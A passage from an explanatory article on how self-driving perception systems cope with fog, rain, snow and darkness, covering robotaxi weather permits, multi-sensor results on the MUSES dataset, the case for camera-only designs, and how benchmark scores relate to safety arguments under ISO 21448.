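California's permits include such limits. In 2021, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Waymo to operate commercially in rain and light fog, and Cruise in light rain and light fog. Cruise's 2022 permit for paid driverless rides excluded heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow. Cruise has since closed its robotaxi business. Operators can also suspend service during a particular storm, as Waymo did in the San Francisco Bay Area in December 2025 during a flash-flood warning.

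An operator may suspend service because roads are impassable or passengers could be stranded, even if its perception software works well enough, so a suspension doesn't measure what that software can do. A Cityscapes-style score also can't capture the danger of flooding, because none of the 19 classes is standing water. A model could label a flooded underpass as road without lowering its score.

A fog limit that uses the word "light" also needs a number. Foggy Cityscapes defines its fog densities by visibility in metres, and a robotaxi operator could state its limit in the same unit. The car would then have to estimate visibility while driving and stop safely when visibility fell below the limit. NHTSA is investigating the same ability to recognise a degraded view in Tesla's cars.

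### What each sensor adds in MUSES

Robotaxis such as Waymo's carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and works in complete darkness. Radar uses radio waves, which fog and rain hardly affect. MUSES, a dataset recorded in Switzerland between November 2022 and July 2023, lets researchers measure how much such sensors help. The recording car also had an event camera, which registers brightness changes at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures, so it handles strong contrasts better.

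The sensors differ greatly in resolution. The specifications that Brödermann and colleagues list imply that, at 100 metres, one camera pixel covers about 7 centimetres, neighbouring lidar points are about 35 centimetres apart, and one radar step covers about 1.6 metres. A pedestrian half a metre wide spans seven camera pixels and one or two lidar points, but only a third of a radar step. Lidar and radar can show that something is there, but its outline has to come mostly from the camera.

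MUSES has 500 images from clear days, 1,000 from days with fog, rain or snow, and 1,000 from nights. Three-quarters of the night images combine darkness with fog, rain or snow, a combination ACDC avoided. Annotators followed a two-stage protocol like ACDC's, but in the second stage they could also consult lidar data, event-camera data and a brightened version of the image. These additions raised the share of labelled pixels from about 68% to 78.5% and the number of labelled objects by roughly half. The gains were largest for fog and night images.

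The extra labels made the test much harder. A camera-only network scored 58.0% on the first-stage labels and 46.9% on the final ones. These scores are panoptic quality (PQ), which counts objects as well as pixels:

PQ = (sum of the IoUs of matched segments) / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

Here TP is the number of predicted segments that match a true one with an IoU above 50%, FP the number of false segments and FN the number of missed ones. Suppose an image has ten people. A model detects eight of them with an average IoU of 80%, misses two and predicts one that isn't there. Its PQ for people is 6.4 / (8 + 0.5 + 1), or 67%. Unlike mIoU, PQ falls by about as much when the model misses a distant pedestrian as when it misses a near one.

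Brödermann and colleagues trained the same type of network with different sensors. The third column gives the range for three networks that each combined the camera with one other sensor.

| PQ, % | Camera only | Camera plus one sensor | All four sensors | Gain from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 48.8 | 52.1–54.2 | 55.3 | 6.5 |
| Fog | 46.5 | 49.4–49.9 | 50.3 | 3.8 |
| Rain | 45.4 | 48.2–52.2 | 53.8 | 8.4 |
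| Snow | 42.2 | 42.6–47.6 | 47.9 | 5.7 |
| Day | 49.4 | 51.7–53.7 | 54.1 | 4.7 |
| Night | 39.4 | 42.2–48.0 | 49.7 | 10.3 |
| All images | 46.9 | 49.5–52.7 | 53.6 | 6.7 |

The other sensors helped most at night. With all four sensors, the network did as well in the dark as the camera-only network did by day. Most of the gain came from the first sensor added, and the best pair of sensors scored less than a point below all four overall.

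The gain was smallest in fog, even smaller than in clear weather. Lidar is a likely reason, because fog scatters its pulses. In MUSES's fog, 22% of the labelled objects had no lidar returns and 43% had fewer than ten. Radar should be less affected, but it is too coarse to outline an object, and detecting only that something is 60 metres ahead does not improve PQ. That information could be enough for a car approaching a stopped truck in fog to start braking. Radar might therefore have helped more in crashes like those in NHTSA's files than these scores suggest.

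The gains reflect more than weather robustness. Each added sensor had its own backbone, which made the four-sensor network much larger, and the paper includes no camera-only network of equal size for comparison. The larger network may explain part of the 6.5-point gain in clear weather. The labels may also favour the additional sensors, since annotators used lidar and event data to find objects that were hard to see in the image. However, Brödermann and colleagues combined the sensors in a simple way and expect specialised designs to do better.

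The team also treated the recording car's lidar cover and the window in front of its cameras with a water-repellent coating and wiped them regularly. Customers' cars don't get this care, and in ordinary use dirt and ice can block several sensors at once.

### The case for cameras alone

Two common arguments for using cameras alone are that radar adds noise to the signal and that people drive using their eyes. The argument about noise has some merit. If radar indicates an obstacle under a bridge and the camera shows a clear road, the software has to choose which reading to act on, and a wrong choice means either a collision or sudden, unnecessary braking.

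Better networks have also gained more from camera images than many researchers expected. On ACDC's night images, the best score for a network trained only on Cityscapes labels rose from 30.1% in 2021 to 70.6% with Rein-G. On MUSES, a larger backbone raised a camera-only network's mIoU from 70.7% to 77.1%. This gain isn't directly comparable with the PQ gains in the table, but it shows that segmentation can improve without more sensors. Cameras are also cheap, and a manufacturer can update the software in cars it has already sold.

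Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" in its cameras eliminates the loss of performance from glare. If this means the network reads raw sensor values instead of a processed picture, the idea is reasonable. In the thickest simulated fog described earlier, the pedestrian at 100 metres differed from the wall by a fifth of a step in an ordinary 8-bit image. A 12-bit sensor has steps 16 times finer, so the difference would be about three steps. Whether a network could use that difference depends on the sensor's noise. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results on the technique in reduced visibility.

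The comparison with human eyes is less convincing. People also crash in fog, and careful drivers slow down when they can't see far. A camera-only car could do the same, but only if it detected that visibility had dropped. The crashes that NHTSA reviewed suggest that Tesla's system often didn't. Radar would make the car less dependent on detecting poor visibility in fog, but the car would still need to be able to do so.

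### From a benchmark score to a safety argument

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. An example is a working camera whose network mistakes a pedestrian in fog for a wall. A broken camera falls under another standard, ISO 26262. Manufacturers using ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, such as fog or low sun, that can turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. They then reduce the risk by improving the system or restricting its use, and test for dangerous situations they hadn't thought of.

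An ACDC score could help at the first step. If a network's IoU for people halves in fog, its developer needs to investigate the weakness, and the result can justify excluding dense fog from the operational design domain. A high score is much weaker evidence that the car is safe in fog, and ISO 21448 sets no minimum mIoU.

A test set may not match the domain, even if both have the same description. Brödermann and colleagues trained a Mask2Former network on ACDC, where it scored 76.3%. It scored 66.9% on MUSES, which also covers Swiss roads at night and in fog, rain and snow, but has a different camera, mixed weather and harder labels. The same network trained on MUSES reached 77.1% there. A developer whose safety case described the domain as "Swiss roads in adverse weather" could therefore cite either 76.3% or 66.9% for the ACDC-trained network.

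A larger difficulty is the step from wrong pixels to a dangerous manoeuvre. For one kind of collision, a simple estimate would be:

collisions per hour = N × P(missed too long) × P(no backup) × P(impact)

N is the number of times per hour that somebody is in the car's path. The first probability is that the network misses the person for so long that the planner can't respond normally. The second is that no other sensor or driver notices in time, and the third is that the car then hits the person. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having gone wrong, and mIoU measures none of these values.

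The chance of missing a pedestrian for too long depends heavily on whether errors persist from frame to frame. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the planner needs at least one detection in ten frames, which is a third of a second at 30 frames per second. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing her in all ten frames would be one in ten billion. If the network misses her because fog hides her throughout, the chance stays close to one in ten. Networks with these two error patterns could have the same score on still images.

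Detection distance matters as much. With the same half-second delay and wet-road braking as in the earlier stopping example, a car needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h but about 91 from 100 km/h. If fog delays detection until the pedestrian is 60 metres away, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits her at roughly 63 km/h. A system that relies on the driver has to give its warning earlier still, because a driver who takes two seconds to react at 100 km/h needs about 133 metres to stop.

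In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for several of these missing quantities, including the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to give a warning. Segmentation benchmarks could similarly report the share of pedestrians found at each distance. MUSES has lidar distances for many of its objects, but in fog the lidar often fails on the ones that matter.

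### Studies of perception errors and driving

Few studies connect perception errors with driving, and the best-known ones don't test segmentation on real adverse-weather images. In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) trained agents to act in simulated environments, including city streets. Agents given segmentation and depth maps along with the image learned faster and performed better than agents given only the image, and even imperfect predicted maps helped. This supports the assumption that segmentation is useful for driving, but it doesn't show how many more collisions result from each point of IoU lost.

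Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) came closer to measuring the consequences of detection errors in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a planner to predict the car's path from the positions of surrounding objects. They then measured how much the predicted path changed when they replaced the true objects in a scene with a detector's output. A phantom car directly ahead changes the path far more than a missed car behind a wall. In their study, human judgements of which errors were more dangerous agreed with this measure more often than with the standard detection score.

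The method works on boxes around objects, but researchers could apply it to segmentation by giving a planner the true and the predicted label maps. The result would depend on the planner, since a cautious one may brake for errors that another ignores. The method would also measure changes in the planned path, not crashes. Counting collisions requires a simulator or a test track, where the planner's decisions affect what happens next. Simulated weather is a poor guide to real fog and darkness (the correlations with ACDC were 0.35 and 0.27), so a track with real darkness and artificial fog would give more reliable results.
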